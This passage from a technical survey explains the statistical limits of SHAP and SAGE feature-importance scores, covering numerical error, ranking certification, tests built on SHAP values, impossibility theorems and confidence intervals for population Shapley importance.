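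Conditional fill-in also requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. Suppose an analyst of the three-feature example estimates the correlation between X1 and X2 as 0.7 when it is really 0.8. The conditional SHAP value of X2 is then 0.7·X2 instead of 0.8·X2, an error of one eighth on every row. SAGE is much less sensitive to this mistake if the analyst evaluates the losses on real rows. The SAGE value of X2 is 1.26 instead of 1.28, because a prediction slightly off the best one adds very little squared error.

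Gnasso bounds the error in a SAGE-type score that comes from choosing the wrong family of dependence models. The error is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the best model in the family is from the true dependence. If the family contains the true dependence, this error disappears as the sample grows. An analyst who doesn't know the true dependence can't calculate the divergence, which makes the bound less useful.

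Gnasso also describes a bias that arises even when the dependence model is correct. Suppose the program estimates a coalition's prediction by averaging B random draws. Noise in this average raises the expected squared error by the variance of the draws divided by B. In Gnasso's score, which measures squared distance from the model's own full prediction, this inflates every coalition's loss by the same factor, 1 + 1/B. With 20 draws, all the scores are 5% too high. The ranking doesn't change, but a confidence interval would be centred on the wrong number. To remove the bias, the program can split the draws into two halves, compute the error from each, and multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

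Mean absolute SHAP has a related bias that can affect selection. Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is zero on every row, but sampling coalitions adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. These errors would cancel in a plain average, but the average of their absolute values is about 0.04. The analyst can reduce it only by sampling more coalitions per row, not by adding rows. So a rule that keeps every feature with a score above zero, which Salhi and colleagues used with a tree ensemble, would make no sense with KernelSHAP.

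### Measuring the error and certifying a ranking

The most direct way to measure the sampling error is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds. The standard deviation of a feature's score across the runs estimates the standard error of a single run. If the background sample changes along with the seed, the standard deviation also includes the error from filling in the absent features.

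One run is often enough to estimate the numerical error. In permutation sampling, the score is an average of m independent draws, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the draws divided by √m. KernelSHAP is more complicated because all the scores come from one regression. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) reports that Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP's estimates are approximately normal in large samples, with negligible bias, and gave a way to estimate their variance. An analyst can therefore give each KernelSHAP score an interval of about two standard errors on either side.

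Separate intervals don't settle whether a ranking is right, partly because the analyst decides which features to compare after seeing which came out on top. Goldwasser and Hooker's test accounts for the top feature having been selected for its high estimate, which an ordinary one-sided test against the second-ranked feature doesn't do. If the second-ranked feature is the hardest to rule out as the true top feature, their test is equivalent to an ordinary two-sided comparison of the two. To certify an ordering, the procedure tests the first feature against all the others, then the second against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. A second procedure certifies the set of top K features but not their order.

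Goldwasser and Hooker tried both procedures on neural networks trained on five datasets with between 12 and 30 features. They picked 30 rows from each dataset, ran permutation sampling and KernelSHAP 50 times per row, and treated the most common ranking as correct. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the procedures certified a false result in at most 4% of the runs for any row. At permitted rates of 10% and 20%, the highest error rates were 8% and 12%. The theory assumes that the scores of different features are independent, which isn't quite true for KernelSHAP, but the error rates still stayed below the permitted rates.

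For more than a quarter of the rows in a German credit dataset with 20 features, the procedures couldn't confirm even the top-ranked feature at the 5% level. The median number of confirmed ranks was one at that level and two at the 20% level. Most of the ranks in a table of the ten most important features for a single prediction may therefore be unconfirmed, although a larger sample of coalitions would confirm more of them.

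The analyst can't simply keep sampling until the test succeeds, because repeated testing increases the chance of a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features whose order is unclear and draws new ones, using a formula for the number needed per feature:

n = (z / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two features' added contributions, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. For scores of 0.10 and 0.09 with standard deviations of 0.2, the formula gives about 3,070 samples, slightly below the 3,200 calculated earlier with 2 in place of 1.96. Goldwasser and Hooker recommend adding about 10% as a buffer. On a census dataset, StableSHAP took only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which clearly ranked first, and used additional samples for features with similar scores.

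The other solution, SPRT-SHAP, keeps all the samples but requires stronger evidence, which lets the analyst test at any time. It was so conservative that, with a permitted error rate of 10%, it failed to certify the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets within its sampling budget. It could still certify the top five as a set, which is usually enough for feature selection.

These procedures also apply to averages over rows, such as mean absolute SHAP and SAGE. If the rows to explain are a random sample, the error bars can account for the sampling of both rows and coalitions. But the fitted model stays fixed. With enough computing time, the numerical error bars around HbA1c's score of 1.052 in the B12 study would shrink to zero, but a model trained on a different 205 patients could still give HbA1c a very different score.

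## Why an attribution score carries no significance test

Removing the numerical error from a score does not turn it into a significance test. Such a test needs four things:

- a population quantity, which stays the same when someone draws a new dataset
- a null hypothesis about that quantity, for example that it is zero
- the distribution of the score when the null hypothesis is true
- a cut-off based on that distribution, which gives the test a known error rate

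Mean absolute SHAP, as studies usually report it, comes without a significance test. It describes one trained model, and studies seldom state a hypothesis about it. The typical score of an irrelevant feature depends on the number of rows, the noise in the outcome and the training method, none of which appear on a SHAP chart.

Researchers usually decide by habit how many features to show in a SHAP plot. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, searched PubMed for papers on machine learning and SHAP from the first week of April 2024 and could read 33 of the 38 they found. Among the papers that plotted only some of their features, 15% used a feature-selection method to decide how many. Most showed 10, 15 or 20 without giving a reason. Only one paper applied statistics to its SHAP values, and it did so to summarise rather than check them. Joseph (2024), in *From interpretability to inference*, calls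 the division of a prediction into Shapley values "descriptive" because it lacks a statistical theory.

### Four sources of variation

A feature's score can change for four separate reasons:

- **Numerical approximation:** the program samples different coalitions or fill-in values.
- **Rows explained:** the analyst averages the SHAP values over different rows.
- **Model training:** the same data produce a different model, because of a new random seed or a new split into training and test rows.
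- **Draw of the dataset:** the study recruits different patients.

A linear regression shows how unequal these can be. Suppose there are 400 rows, the noise has variance 1, and the features are standard normal and uncorrelated in the sample. A feature's SHAP value in a given row is then its fitted coefficient times its value in that row. A standard normal variable is on average 0.80 away from zero, so the mean absolute SHAP is 0.80 times the size of the coefficient, and a feature with a coefficient of 0.1 scores 0.08. The table shows how much this score typically varies.

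| Source | Typical variation in a score of 0.08 |
|---|---|
| Numerical approximation | 0 (the formula is exact) |
| Rows explained, 400 at a time | 0.003 |
| Model training | 0 (least squares has one solution) |
| Draw of the dataset | 0.04 |

Error bars that reflect only the choice of rows would be more than ten times too narrow.

Training a flexible model adds variation of its own. Joseph reanalysed a trial in which members of the public read either a plain text summary of a Bank of England announcement or a friendlier illustrated one, then took a comprehension test. With a neural network, the estimated benefit of the illustrated summary was 1.21 points out of seven. To measure how much this depended on the sample of data, Joseph repeatedly resampled the training rows with replacement, retrained the network and recomputed the Shapley values. This gave a 95% interval of 1.04 to 1.35. Also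 varying the random split into training and test rows widened the interval to 0.90–1.43. For a random forest, this barely changed the interval, from 1.18–1.37 to 1.17–1.38.

### What an irrelevant feature scores

If we add a feature with no effect on the outcome to the linear example, its fitted coefficient will almost certainly not be zero, because the noise in 400 rows doesn't cancel out exactly. The coefficient has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05 and an average size of 0.04, so the feature's expected mean absolute SHAP value is 0.04 × 0.80, or about 0.03. Salhi and colleagues kept every variable with a score above zero. With a linear regression, that rule would have kept all 50 variables.

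With many irrelevant features, the largest score matters more than the typical one. Among 100 irrelevant features, the largest fitted coefficient is on average 2.75 standard errors from zero.

| Feature | Expected mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|
| One irrelevant feature | 0.03 |
| The highest-scoring of 100 irrelevant features | 0.11 |
| A real feature with a coefficient of 0.1 | 0.08 |

The real feature outranks all 100 irrelevant ones only about a quarter of the time. Computing attributions for a million new rows wouldn't help, because the fitted coefficients would stay the same.

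Selecting the features with the top scores makes this problem worse. Suppose the dataset has ten real features with coefficients of 0.1 as well as the 100 irrelevant ones, and the analyst keeps the top ten. About five of those will be irrelevant, with an average score of about 0.09, though a model with the true coefficients would give them scores of zero. The real features in the top ten will average about 0.11 instead of 0.08, because features whose coefficients were overestimated in this sample are more likely to be selected.

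In this simple case we can supply the missing distribution and build a proper test. If the true coefficient is zero, the score exceeds 0.078 in 5% of datasets, so 0.078 is the cut-off for a single feature at the 5% level. But the cut-off depends on the sample size, which means that the same bar can be weak or overwhelming evidence:

| Rows | p-value for a score of 0.08 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.046 |
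| 1,600 | 0.00006 |

At 400 rows, the cut-off has to rise to about 0.14 to keep the chance of selecting any of 100 irrelevant features below 5%. A real feature with a coefficient of 0.1 would pass it only 7% of the time. A valid test shows that the data contain too little information to detect such a feature reliably, but it can't add the missing information.

This test is the ordinary test of a regression coefficient, and SHAP adds nothing to it. For a random forest or a neural network, there is no such simple formula for the distribution of an irrelevant feature's score. Researchers have tried several shortcuts to get a p-value anyway.

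### Tests over rows

A SHAP program returns a value for each feature in each row. Analysts can mistake a column of 400 SHAP values for a sample of 400 measurements and run a t-test on it.

CLE-SH, a Python package by Kim, Lee and Seo, automates this. It ranks the features by mean absolute SHAP and compares each one with the next. It uses a paired t-test if the values look normally distributed, and otherwise a Wilcoxon test, which works on ranks. Each p-value below 0.05 marks a place where the ranking could be cut, and by default the package chooses a cut that leaves between 10 and 20 features.

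The model stays fixed, so the null hypothesis is that the two features have the same average importance *to this model* over the population of rows. Suppose that in the linear example an irrelevant feature happens to get a fitted coefficient of 0.14 and a real one gets 0.10. Their scores are 0.112 and 0.080. Over 400 rows the difference has a standard error of about 0.005, so the t-statistic is about 6, which is very strong evidence that the irrelevant feature is more important to this model. That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't carry over to the population, where the real feature is more important.

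Testing whether a single feature's mean absolute SHAP value is above zero is even less useful. In a linear model, the fitted coefficient multiplies both the mean and its standard error, so it cancels out of the t-statistic. With 400 rows, the t-statistic is about 26 whether the coefficient is 0.1 or 0.000001.

Bootstrapping the rows while keeping the model fixed has the same flaw. Retraining the model on each bootstrap sample, as Joseph does, captures the right variation, but an interval for mean absolute SHAP still can't be used to test for zero in the usual way. An average of absolute values is never negative, so in a linear regression every resampled score is above zero and the interval excludes zero even for irrelevant features.

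CLE-SH also tests whether each selected continuous feature's values are significantly related to its SHAP values, by fitting a line, a quadratic and an S-shaped curve. Across five biomedical datasets, it found a significant relationship for all 51 features it examined, including 11 from a breast-cancer dataset with 198 patients, where the model's AUC was only 0.72. These results are unsurprising, because the SHAP program computes each SHAP value from the feature's own value.

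Kim and colleagues intend the package for early exploration, and they warn that even negligible effects can get small p-values in very large datasets. This warning is too mild, because when the model is held fixed, a feature can get a tiny p-value even if its effect in the population is exactly zero, and 400 rows are enough for this to happen.

### Regressing the outcome on SHAP values

A better idea is to bring the true outcomes back in. Joseph's method, called Shapley regression, trains the model on one set of rows, computes SHAP values for a second set, and then fits an ordinary regression to the outcomes in the second set:

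y = β₀ + β₁φ₁ + … + β_dφ_d + error

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the SHAP values of the d features. Joseph proves that if the model converges to the truth as the data grow, the coefficients converge to 1 for features in the true relationship and to 0 for the others. The null hypothesis is that a feature's coefficient is zero or negative. The test is one-sided because a SHAP value already has the sign of the effect the model learned, so only a positive coefficient means the model was right.

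This works as it should in the linear example, where an irrelevant feature passes a 5% test 5% of the time. Each SHAP value is the fitted coefficient times the feature, so the regression on new rows amounts to an ordinary regression on the features, plus a check that the sign matches the one from training.

The test needs rows that the model was not trained on. On the training rows the sign always matches, which doubles the error rate to 10% even for a linear model. The error rate can be far higher with flexible models. If a model reproduces its training outcomes exactly, the SHAP values add up to those outcomes, so every coefficient is 1, no residual error remains, and every feature passes.

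Joseph also requires the model's error to shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. The error of flexible models often shrinks more slowly. The proposed remedy is to split the data into more folds, so that each model trains on nearly all the rows. With 10,000 rows and an error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, Joseph's formula gives 101 folds.

Joseph tried the method on simulated data with a treatment and two other variables, where the outcome depended on the treatment and on two interactions. Random forests, support vector machines and neural networks all separated these three components from the spurious ones once they had a few hundred to a thousand rows.

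A failure to reject is harder to interpret, because the test concerns what one model has learned. In the Bank of England trial, Joseph tested whether the predicted differences in benefit among people who read the illustrated summary matched their actual scores. The p-values from seven models, all tested on the same participants and scores, ranged from below 0.01 to 0.37, and three were below 0.05. A high p-value can therefore mean that a feature is irrelevant or that the model learned its effect badly.

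A rejection can also mislead, because the regression controls for the other features' SHAP values rather than the features themselves. Suppose training in the three-feature example produced a poor model whose prediction rises with X2 but depends on X1 only through whether X1 is above average. The model loses information about X1 that X2 can partly supply. In the population, the regression gives X2 a slope of 0.98 per unit, so a large sample would make X2 highly significant even though it adds nothing once X1 is known.

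With conditional fill-in, the same thing happens even if the model is perfect. In the three-feature example, X2 then gets SHAP values of 0.8·X2. The SHAP values of all three features add up to the best possible prediction, so the regression gives each feature a coefficient of exactly 1. X2 passes the test, although the model ignores it and it has no conditional relevance. (Joseph fills in absent features from a background dataset, which avoids this particular problem.)

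van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use a test of this kind with conditional fill-in. They trained a type of random forest on 676 patients with colorectal cancer to predict relapse, and computed SHAP values for 169 others. Their null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of a feature's SHAP value once the other features' SHAP values are known. One version of the test compares how well two regressions fit, with and without the feature's SHAP values. Another groups patients whose other SHAP values are similar and shuffles within the groups, which requires fewer assumptions but has less power.

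The regression version divided the credit in two ways. The first used the ordinary Shapley value. The second averaged only over orders in which the genes are added before the tumour stage, on the grounds that genes influence the stage and not the reverse.

| Feature | p-value, all orders | p-value, genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| All gene variables | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| Low-dimensional gene summaries | 0.10 | 0.007 |
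| Gender | 0.045 | 0.16 |

Both columns use the same model, patients and outcomes, and differ only in how the method shares out credit. At the 5% level, the gene summaries are significant in one column and gender is significant in the other. Both p-values can be valid, but they are for different hypotheses, neither of which is that a feature can be dropped.

van de Wiel and colleagues did measure the effect of dropping the genes. The C-index, which is the chance that a model correctly ranks which of two patients relapses first, fell from 0.754 to 0.731. They regard this small drop as a misleading measure of how much genes matter, because the tumour stage carries part of the genes' influence. That is a reasonable view for a biologist. A hospital deciding whether to pay for gene tests on top of staging should pay more attention to the drop than to the p-value of 0.00002. They also state plainly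 that their tests take the trained model as given and leave out the uncertainty from training it.

### Turning the regression into a selection rule

*shap-select* (Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same regression to select features. The method trains a model once, computes SHAP values on a validation set, and regresses the outcome on them. It then removes the SHAP column with the lowest t-value, refits the regression and repeats. It always removes features with negative coefficients, because their SHAP values tend to push predictions away from the truth.

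The repetition handles duplicate features. Two identical features may both be insignificant at first, but after the procedure removes one, the other can become significant.

This is a sensible fast heuristic, and using a validation set makes it better than most SHAP-based selection. But the threshold doesn't have the error rate that its name suggests. For outcomes with several classes, Kraev and colleagues correct the p-values for the number of classes but not for the number of features, so with 100 irrelevant features a few will usually pass by chance. Repeatedly dropping the weakest column and refitting on the same rows also makes the remaining p-values too small, a problem that selective inference was developed to solve. And removing a column of SHAP values is not the same as retraining the model without the feature.

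The evidence for shap-select comes from one dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. With the six features that shap-select chose, the model had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed frauds against false alarms) of 0.870, compared with 0.859 for all 30 features and 0.881 for the 11 features chosen by Boruta, an older method. The reported accuracies imply 23, 25 and 21 errors respectively in about 57,000 test transactions. Six features did about as well as 30, which is useful to know, but differences of two errors are too small to rank the methods. The dataset also can't show how often shap-select keeps an irrelevant feature, because nobody knows which of its features are irrelevant.

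### P-values for a model of the model

The φ-test also attaches p-values to SHAP-selected features, but without using the outcomes. Its latest version, renamed *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), has a more modest aim. It keeps the top features by mean absolute SHAP, fits a linear regression to the model's *predictions* using only those features, and reports the coefficients with standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values.

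The null hypothesis is that a feature has a coefficient of zero in the best linear approximation to the fitted model, given the other selected features. This can be false even for a feature that is pure noise. In the version of the linear example where all 100 features are irrelevant, suppose we keep the top ten. The tenth has a fitted coefficient of about 0.08. Its standard error in the table is only about 0.02, because the error term in this regression contains only what the 90 omitted features contribute to the predictions. Its t-statistic is therefore above 4, and all ten features look highly significant. For inference about the outcome, the relevant standard error is 0.05, which would make the tenth feature's t-statistic about 1.6.

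The null hypothesis can also be true for a feature that the model relies on heavily. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that depends on the square of X1 and linearly on X2, where X1 is symmetric around zero and independent of X2. X1 can have the higher mean absolute SHAP value, but its linear coefficient is zero because the predictions rise equally as X1 moves away from zero in either direction.

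The revised φ-test paper acknowledges that its table describes the trained model's behaviour and that the p-values are "not selection-adjusted guarantees" for the whole procedure. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* likewise reports that the original φ-test claimed selective inference while treating the set of features screened by SHAP as fixed, and that the revision offers only nominal estimates of uncertainty.

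The intervals are sometimes too narrow, even as a description of the model. Kim and colleagues trained random forests on seven datasets with simulated outcomes and compared each interval with the coefficient computed from the full dataset. In six datasets, the intervals contained that coefficient at least 97% of the time. In the seventh, a dataset of California house prices, they contained it only 75% of the time, and the estimated sign was wrong a quarter of the time. Coverage of the true population coefficient could be lower, because the full dataset includes the rows used for each estimate.

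### Questions about the model itself

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values can't settle some natural questions about the fitted model, even though these questions involve no sampling from a population.

Reading a SHAP value can be treated as a hypothesis test. A user has the SHAP values for one row and wants to know how the model's prediction changes when one feature changes slightly. The null hypothesis might be that the prediction stays flat, and the alternative that it rises at a certain rate. The user applies a rule to the SHAP values, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is the lowest such probability across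 all models that fit the hypothesis in question.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The method must be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. For any such method and any rule,

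specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the SHAP values and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so the SHAP values guarantee no improvement on guessing.

For example, when a model has one feature, completeness requires the SHAP value to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, and we are explaining the row x = 0.

| Model | Behaviour near x = 0 | SHAP value at x = 0 |
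|---|---|---|
| always 0 | flat | 0 |
| x | rises with slope 1 | 0 |
| 0 if x is between −0.2 and 0.2, otherwise −3.125 × (\|x\| − 0.2) | flat | 1 |

The third model's predictions fall on both sides of the row and average −1, so the SHAP value is 1 even though small changes in x have no effect there. By bending the model far from the row, we can combine any local behaviour with any SHAP value. The argument extends to models with many features by linearity, because we can let the other features have no effect. The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to bend this way, and most neural networks are.

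Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. This is close to feature selection, since researchers could use that interpretation to decide which criteria to relax. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion has only two (applied or not). But the inference is still unsafe, because in Huang and Marques-Silva's switch, x3 scored zero on a row where its value was needed to guarantee the prediction.

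### How much a worst-case theorem proves

The theorem shows that no rule works for *every* model in a flexible family. It does not establish how often SHAP misleads people about the models they actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address that question in two ways.

The paper first considers random models of the form a·xⁿ − x at the point x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. It puts the chance that the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs at between 25% and 50%. For example, if n = 2 and the background rows have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75, the SHAP value is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The SHAP value is positive only if a exceeds 4, while the slope is positive once a exceeds 0.5. The signs disagree for every a in between, or about 31% of the models.

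They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 rows per network. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, up or down, and recorded how the prediction changed. One task was to tell from the SHAP value whether raising the feature would increase the prediction more than lowering it. The other was to tell whether the prediction was unusually sensitive to the feature. They tried 40 different cut-offs for each task. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the row, such as its gradient, were sometimes much better on tabular data but no better on images.

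These experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they are a limited guide to feature selection. The tasks concern small changes to one row, while SHAP compares the row with the whole background, so its poor performance on them is unsurprising. Selection also normally uses scores averaged over many rows, which contain more information than the scores for one row. In the one-feature table, for example, only the model that is always 0 has a *mean absolute* SHAP of zero. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, because a simple formula links their SHAP values to their slopes.

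An analyst can answer a question about the model more directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose we know that any model that responds to the feature must show a clear response on at least a tenth of the interval of interest. Then 22 random trials have a 90% chance of finding that response, and a model that doesn't respond never produces a false positive. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version, in which a limit on how steep the model can be guarantees a minimum share of the interval with a clear response. The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels, they estimate about 20,000 runs for the same 90% chance.

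### The reply that SHAP was never a test

SHAP was built to explain predictions, so it is arguably unfair to fault it for not testing significance. Lundberg and Lee derived it from axioms about dividing a prediction fairly among features and promised no error rates.

de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, put this distinction into words. They call an importance score attributive if it describes what a particular model uses, and selective if it can identify the features in the true relationship. A bank that refuses a loan because of a credit score needs an attributive explanation. The customer wants to know what the bank's model used, and it makes no difference if income is the real cause of default and the credit score only tracks it. A researcher looking for racial bias in the underlying data needs a selective one, because a model can leave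 race out and rely on a person's address instead.

De Marchi and colleagues also argue that scores from a fixed model can't be selective in general. If a model predicts as well as possible and uses a feature, replacing that feature's values will normally make the predictions worse, even if the feature was unnecessary. For instance, a boosted tree usually splits first on the feature that tracks the outcome most closely. In Ma and Tourani's example that would be S, which is redundant once the other three features are known. A model refitted without S could predict just as well, so de Marchi and colleagues hold that only methods that refit the model can be selective. They call the behaviour of fixed-model scores "intended behavior", not a defect.

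SHAP is meant to describe a model's predictions, so the lack of a significance test does not make the method broken. However, a small SHAP value is not enough to justify removing a feature. Anyone removing it would need to establish separately that the feature adds no predictive information in the population and that the model can do without it.

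## Putting confidence intervals and p-values on Shapley importance

To give an importance score an error rate, a researcher first has to replace the score of one fitted model with a quantity that belongs to the population. The Shapley values 2.72, 1.28 and 1.00 in the three-feature example are such quantities, because they divide up the variance that the best possible predictions explain. Nobody knows those predictions in practice, so the researcher has to estimate the values from a limited number of rows and work out how far off the estimates are likely to be. Several groups have done this for different versions of Shapley importance. Their methods test different hypotheses, so someone selecting features needs to know which hypothesis a p-value refers to.

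### Plug-in bias, influence functions and cross-fitting

The simplest estimate of Shapley importance, called a plug-in estimate, treats the trained model as the truth, which can bias the score. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are both standard normal, and a training method that shrinks coefficients returns the model 0.9·X. The true mean squared SHAP of X is 1, but the plug-in estimate is 0.81. Flexible methods shrink or smooth on purpose because this improves their predictions, so the bias does not average out across datasets. As the sample grows, the bias also tends to fall more slowly than the random error, so a large sample can give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

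Variance explained is much less sensitive to this problem. On new rows, the model 0.9·X reduces the squared error by 0.99, compared with 1 for the best possible model. The squared error curve is flat at its minimum, so a mistake of 0.1 in the coefficient adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the error.

A correction can make mean squared SHAP equally robust. In this example, the analyst squares each row's SHAP value and adds twice the SHAP value times the residual (the actual outcome minus the prediction). The added term averages 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which raises the estimate from 0.81 to 0.99.

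Such corrections come from the influence function, which measures how much each row affects an estimate. For a plain average, a row's influence is its value minus the average. For the corrected score, it is the row's squared SHAP value plus its correction, minus the average of these sums. The standard error is the standard deviation of the influences divided by √n, which is about 0.12 here with 400 rows. It would be about 0.07 if the analyst kept the model fixed and considered only the choice of rows, because that calculation omits the effect of noisy outcomes on training.

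The third ingredient is cross-fitting, which evaluates a model only on rows it wasn't trained on. Without it, a linear regression on 20 irrelevant features and 100 rows appears to explain about 20% of the variance in those rows, so the features seem to matter. In five-fold cross-fitting, the analyst splits the rows into five parts, trains the model on four, evaluates it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for evaluation.

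### Population importance from retrained models

Williamson and Feng apply the Shapley formula to the best accuracy that any model could achieve with the features in a coalition. The analyst chooses the measure of accuracy, such as R² or AUC. With variance explained, the importances are the familiar 2.72, 1.28 and 1.00. A feature has zero importance only if adding it to a coalition never improves the best possible model.

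The estimate takes three steps, which an R function described on RDocumentation carries out:

1. Sample coalitions at random, using the same weights as KernelSHAP.
2. Train a separate model for each distinct coalition and estimate its accuracy by cross-fitting.
3. Run KernelSHAP's regression on these accuracies, with the constraint that the importances add up to the accuracy gained by using all the features.

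Retraining avoids the fill-in problem, because no model ever has to predict on an impossible row. The price is that the analyst has to train many models. Williamson and Feng's main theoretical result limits how many. With n rows and m sampled coalitions, the variance of the estimate is approximately

A/n + B/m

where A reflects the sampling of rows and B the sampling of coalitions. More coalitions can't reduce the first term, so there is little point in letting m grow faster than n. The confidence interval includes both terms.

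The theory assumes independent rows and models whose typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this means an error below 0.1 with 10,000 rows. The resulting loss in accuracy is the square of this error, less than 0.01, which is smaller than the random error from sampling the rows. Nobody has shown that boosted trees always meet this condition, but Williamson and Feng used them in their simulations and the intervals worked.

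Those simulations had 200 features. Three affected the outcome, four were only correlated with one of those three, and 193 were noise. Across 1,000 datasets of each size, from 500 to 4,000 rows, the share of datasets whose 95% interval contained the true value (the coverage) approached 95% as the sample grew. The test rejected at the intended rate for a noise feature and almost always for the three features that affected the outcome. One of the four correlated features had a correlation of 0.7 with one of those three. It did not affect the outcome, but its true importance was 0.04 on the R² scale, so a large enough sample would make it significant.

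Williamson and Feng also predicted deaths in intensive care from 37 features in 4,000 patient records. They trained models for only 119 of the roughly 137 billion coalitions of features, which took two hours. They did the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 86% of feature pairs, compared with about 69% for mean absolute SHAP. This is good evidence that their method depends less on the choice of model than mean absolute SHAP does. But the confidence intervals were wide, so much of the ranking remained uncertain even with 4,000 patients.

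They consider it an advantage of their method that the minimum, average and maximum of the same measurement got similar importances, while SHAP often gave them very different ones. This is reasonable for describing which measurements carry information, but an analyst who keeps the top few features could end up with three summaries of one measurement.

### Intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP

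Whitehouse and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the scores that people plot. They estimate the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value of the true regression function, using interventional fill-in. In the three-feature example, the mean squared values are 4, 0 and 1, and the mean absolute values are about 1.60, 0 and 0.80.

An interventional SHAP value compares the explained row with background rows, so the estimator averages over all pairs of rows (79,800 pairs for 400 rows). The estimator needs two corrections, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the regression function behind them. The second correction weights the rows because the data contain few of the hybrid rows that interventional fill-in creates. Each weight measures how much more common a row would be if the features in a coalition were independent of the rest.

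These weights can be enormous. In the three-feature example, a row with X1 = 2 and X2 = −2 would be about five million times as common if the two features were independent. The theorem requires the average of the squared weights to be finite, and slightly more than that. This condition fails when two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.5 or more, though Whitehouse and colleagues call it a mild assumption. The guarantee therefore does not cover the three-feature example, where the correlation is 0.8.

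The absolute value causes an additional difficulty at zero. The correction approximates the score near the true SHAP value with a straight line, so the score needs a slope there. The square has a slope everywhere, but the absolute value has none at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. When a row's true SHAP value is 0, an error in either direction raises the score, and no linear correction can remove the increase. This matters because a feature may well have no effect for some of the population.

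Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |x| with a smooth function,

|x| · tanh(β|x|)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With β = 20, a SHAP value of 0.5 still counts as 0.5, but 0.05 counts as 0.038 and 0.01 as only 0.002. The function is rounded near zero and almost identical to |x| elsewhere.

The analyst has to increase β with the sample size. If it grows too slowly, the smoothing biases the score, and if it grows too fast, the bend at zero becomes so sharp that the correction fails again. In a typical case with 10,000 rows, β should be between 10 and 100, ignoring constants. The typical error in the estimated SHAP values also has to be below about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for mean squared SHAP. An analyst who wants an interval and has no strong preference between the two scores should probably use mean squared SHAP.

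The paper's experiments use simulated data with five features to test how well a related method learns the SHAP value of each row. They don't test the coverage of the intervals, so it is hard to judge how large a sample the theory needs.

### Intervals for conditional SAGE

Gnasso uses conditional fill-in and measures how close a coalition's expected prediction is to the model's prediction from all features. This version of SAGE divides the variance of the predictions and doesn't use the outcomes, so it describes the population's outcomes only to the extent that the model approximates the true regression function. The null hypothesis is that learning the feature's value doesn't change the expected prediction for any coalition.

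The procedure splits the data into three folds. For each fold, it uses the other two to estimate how the features depend on each other. By default it does this with a Gaussian copula, which converts each feature to a normal scale and describes the dependence by correlations. For every row in the fold, it then adds features in 30 random orders and records how much each one reduces the squared distance from the full prediction. This gives each row one number per feature. A feature's importance is the average of its numbers across the n rows, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

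In simulations with 500 rows, five independent features and the function 2·x1 + x2 + x3, the 95% intervals had coverage between 0.91 and 0.96. In a separate test, the method rejected a true null hypothesis in four of 80 runs. This matches the intended rate of 5%, but with so few runs the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

The intervals did worse when X1 and X2 were correlated:

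| Correlation | Coverage for X1 | Coverage for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

More data made the problem worse in another set of runs with a correlation of 0.9, where coverage for X1 fell from 0.76 with 500 rows to 0.46 with 2,000. The estimates were close to correct on average, but their standard deviation across runs stayed near 0.46 while the reported standard error fell to 0.15. Gnasso attributes this to conditional distributions being hard to estimate when two features nearly determine each other, and recommends treating such features as a group or using a bootstrap standard error.

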